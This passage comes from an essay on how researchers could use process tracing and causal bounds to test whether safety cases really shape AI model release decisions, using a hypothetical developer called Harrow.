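Suppose Harrow's staff start using the model in January, ten customers get it in February, 500 get it in March and everybody gets it in April. The safety team completes its case on 20 March. By then, hundreds of businesses have built products on the model and withdrawing it would be expensive. Each step makes the next harder to refuse, so there may be no meeting at which anyone really decides to release it.

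Bennett and Checkel suggest starting at a point when more than one outcome was still possible, but researchers can disagree about when that was. Robert Putnam traced political differences between northern and southern Italy in the late twentieth century back to the eleventh, and critics objected that he had neglected more recent events. Someone who starts with Harrow's approval in April risks neglecting earlier ones. Bennett and Checkel also advise looking at moments when things could have changed but didn't. At Harrow, one such moment might be a February meeting where leaders discussed withdrawing the model from its first ten customers and decided to continue.

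There may be no single answer for the release as a whole, so it is usually better to treat each expansion as a separate decision and ask what options remained and what the developer would have lost by stopping. The safety case might have shaped the terms of access in April without affecting the expansion in February. As TASO points out, process tracing adds little when no other outcome was plausible. If nobody could realistically have stopped the April release, the researcher would do better to spend more time on the February records.

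### Records made for reviewers

Developers who know about process tracing could stage the evidence it looks for. A company that has already fixed its launch date could commission a dissent, have the safety team answer it and record a discussion about delaying the launch. With AI, this takes little effort. Barrett and colleagues' concern about AI-written safety cases applies equally to AI-written drafts, objections and replies.

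If companies start producing written dissents because auditors look for them, genuine dissents also become weaker evidence. Suppose a researcher thinks Harrow would have a written dissent with probability 60% under the gating account and 5% under the justification account. Finding one then has a likelihood ratio of 12 in favor of the gating account. If the practice spreads, the probability under the justification account might rise to 50%, and the ratio would fall to 1.2. A company whose reviewers really did argue would then find it much harder to prove that they had.

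Private records are less vulnerable to this, but people in closed meetings also choose arguments to win over colleagues. Jacobs therefore pays attention to what people don't say. When German officials designed the world's first public pension scheme in 1889, they thought of it as insurance and discussed it in actuarial terms. In the records he studied, nobody warned that a future government might raid the fund, not even people whose case the warning would have helped. Politicians emptied the fund within thirty years. The officials' silence is good evidence that thinking of pensions as insurance limited what they noticed.

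A shared omission could be similarly revealing at Harrow. Suppose the safety case leaves out customers who resell access to the model, and neither side mentions them when the leaders argue privately about the launch. This suggests that the leaders were reasoning from the case, especially if resellers had come up in earlier discussions. Somebody staging a debate for auditors would be more likely to include the obvious objections.

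Auditors could also inspect records without telling the company in advance which ones, and rely more on evidence that is expensive to fake. Few companies would leave servers idle for a month or compensate a partner just to make a safety review look serious.

### Models nobody hears about

If a company cancels a model privately, researchers may never learn that it existed. For example, several companies might develop 40 models, with safety cases changing the outcome for ten. If the companies privately cancel six of those ten and release the other four with extra safeguards, the public sees 34 models, four of which show any influence. The observed rate of influence is then 12%, although the true rate is 25%.

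The opposite bias is also possible. Companies may announce the cancellations that make them look careful and keep quiet about those caused by weak demand. Someone who studied only the announced cancellations would then overestimate the influence of safety cases. Without a complete list of cancellations, it is hard to tell which bias is larger.

Each time a developer begins training a model, it could give an independent auditor the model's name and planned launch date, and researchers could then sample from the auditor's list. The list would still omit projects that the developer abandoned before training because it expected them to fail a review.

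Choosing the most interesting cases creates a similar problem. The French study of whether official evaluations changed government policy first assessed 65 evaluations and then, according to TASO, chose eight "best cases" for close analysis. This is a sensible way to learn how evaluations change policy, but it doesn't show how often they do. Similarly, studying only famous AI releases can't show how often safety cases influence release decisions.

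### How likely is it that the case caused one delay?

Suppose researchers had perfect statistics showing that, in otherwise comparable groups, companies delay 50% of releases with an unfavourable safety case and 20% of releases with a favourable one. Harrow's case was unfavourable and its release was delayed. How likely is it that the case caused the delay?

Even perfect statistics of this kind usually give only a range, as Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, explain. Here the range is 60% to 100%, and the lower limit comes from a short formula:

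probability that the case caused the delay ≥ 1 − 0.20/0.50 = 0.60

For example, suppose 50 of 100 releases with unfavourable cases are late. The comparison group implies that 20 of the 100 would have been late even with a favourable case, but nobody can observe which 20. The table shows the two extreme possibilities.

| What would happen to the release | Fewest delays caused by the case | Most delays caused by the case |
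|---|---|---|
| Late only with an unfavourable case | 30 | 50 |
| Late with either kind of case | 20 | 0 |
| Late only with a favourable case | 0 | 20 |
| On time with either kind of case | 50 | 30 |

The case could have caused as few as 30 of the 50 delays (60%) or as many as all 50. If it caused all 50, then 20 of the releases that went out on time would have been late with a *favourable* case. That would be unusual but possible, since a favourable case might encourage leaders to plan a bigger launch that takes longer to prepare. If the researcher can rule out effects like this, the probability that the case caused a given delay is exactly 60%.

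The calculation assumes that the two groups differ only in their safety cases. But models with unfavourable cases probably also have worse test results, and leaders may react to the results alone, as the common-source account predicts. If companies would delay 40% of models with equally bad results even with a favourable case, the lower limit falls to 20%. Missing models also distort the estimate. If half of the 50 delayed models were never released, researchers would see 25 delays among 75 releases and calculate a lower limit of 40% instead of 60%.

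#### Why intermediate steps help only partly

Process tracing looks at what happened between the case and the delay, so it ought to narrow this range. Suppose a safety case can delay a release only by prompting a formal warning to the chief executive. Suppose also that staff send a warning after about 68% of unfavourable cases and 13% of favourable ones, and that companies then delay 68% of releases with a warning and 13% of those without. Together, these steps produce the original delay rates of 50% after unfavourable cases and 20% after favourable ones.

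If the researcher finds a warning in Harrow's files, the lower limit rises only from 60% to 65%. Staff sometimes send warnings even when the case is favourable, and companies sometimes delay releases without a warning. The probability that each step caused the next is at least 80.9%, and both causal links must hold, so the lower limit is 0.809 × 0.809, or about 65%. Dividing the process into ever more steps of the same kind, and finding evidence of every one, would raise the lower limit to only about 71%. The upper limit stays at 100% throughout. These figures assume that nothing else affects both a step and the one after it.

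Some steps are more informative than others. Dawid and colleagues imagine a row of 121 dominoes in which the first and last have both fallen. The probability that the first brought down the last is at least 46.1%. Learning that the second domino fell raises this minimum to 46.3%, while learning that the middle one fell raises it to 50.1%. An email showing that Harrow's safety team sent the case to leaders adds little, like the fall of the second domino, because everyone expected it to exist.

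An intermediate step with no exceptions can be much more useful. Suppose only an unfavourable case can trigger a formal hold, and a hold always delays the release. To match the original rates, 37.5% of unfavourable cases must trigger a hold, and 20% of releases without a hold must be late. If Harrow's files record a hold, the probability that the case caused the delay is exactly 80%, because one in five of these releases would have been late even without the hold. If there was no hold, the probability is zero. With these delay rates, no chain of intermediate steps can raise the lower limit above 80%.

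Knowing the conditions under which a cause works usually helps more. Suppose a server shortage always delays a release, and releases with a favourable safety case are late only because of a shortage. If Harrow had enough servers, its release would have been on time had the case been favourable, so the unfavourable case must have caused the delay. *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Murtas, Dawid and Musio, 2017) also lists measuring additional variables as a way to tighten the bounds. Checking whether Harrow had enough servers could therefore be more useful than finding another email about the safety case.

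Mahoney is more optimistic about breaking a process into small steps, but he relies on generalisations with few exceptions. A rule that no release can go ahead without the chief executive's signature is more like the formal hold than the warning. Smoking-gun evidence can still be strong too. An email in which the chief executive explains the delay is evidence of what they would otherwise have done, not only that some step occurred. The calculation leaves out that kind of evidence.

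### Does the finding apply to other releases?

A researcher who establishes that a safety case delayed Harrow's spring release may still not know whether the same would happen in autumn. That depends on why the case mattered. If reviewers had a veto and still have it, the finding probably still applies. If the case mattered because the chief executive is a former engineer who reads everything, the finding may stop applying when that person leaves the job.

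It is nearly impossible to know in advance how widely an explanation will apply. Bennett and Checkel point out that Darwin built a very general theory from a few species, while Checkel's research on socialisation produced a theory that applied only to contemporary Europe. They recommend working out which conditions an explanation depends on. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* similarly recommends that safety cases explain what observed behaviour would invalidate them. A researcher could likewise state the conditions under which a finding about influence holds. The finding about Harrow, for example, might hold only while reviewers keep their veto and no competitor is about to launch a similar model.

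A hard case is stronger evidence than an easy one, as in Sagan's research on nuclear weapons. A company that delays a model while it is short of money and a rival is about to launch will probably also delay one when it has less to lose. But methodologists have never fully agreed on how far to generalise from a hard case, and it would be risky to extend the finding to a company whose leaders can overrule their reviewers.

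Following one company through several releases is a better test, because the pressures on it change. Judith Goldstein took a similar approach to American trade policy. After the Second World War, Congress and successive presidents kept lowering tariffs even as the country's trade position worsened and industries lobbied for protection, which suggests that they were acting on a belief in free trade. If Harrow still holds back models with gaps in their safety cases after a terrible financial quarter, its earlier caution probably didn't depend only on strong finances.

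To extend the finding to another company, a researcher could look for one with similar models and commercial pressures but no reviewer veto. The two will differ in other ways, so the researcher would have to trace how each company made its release decision to see whether the veto explains the difference.

Companies also change their minds after failures. Peter Hall found that British policymakers kept following Keynesian economics through much of the 1970s and abandoned it only after repeated failures that the theory couldn't explain. A serious incident might change an AI company's habits faster. OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules the month after the Hugging Face attack, so a finding about one of its 2025 releases would be a poor guide to a release in late 2026.
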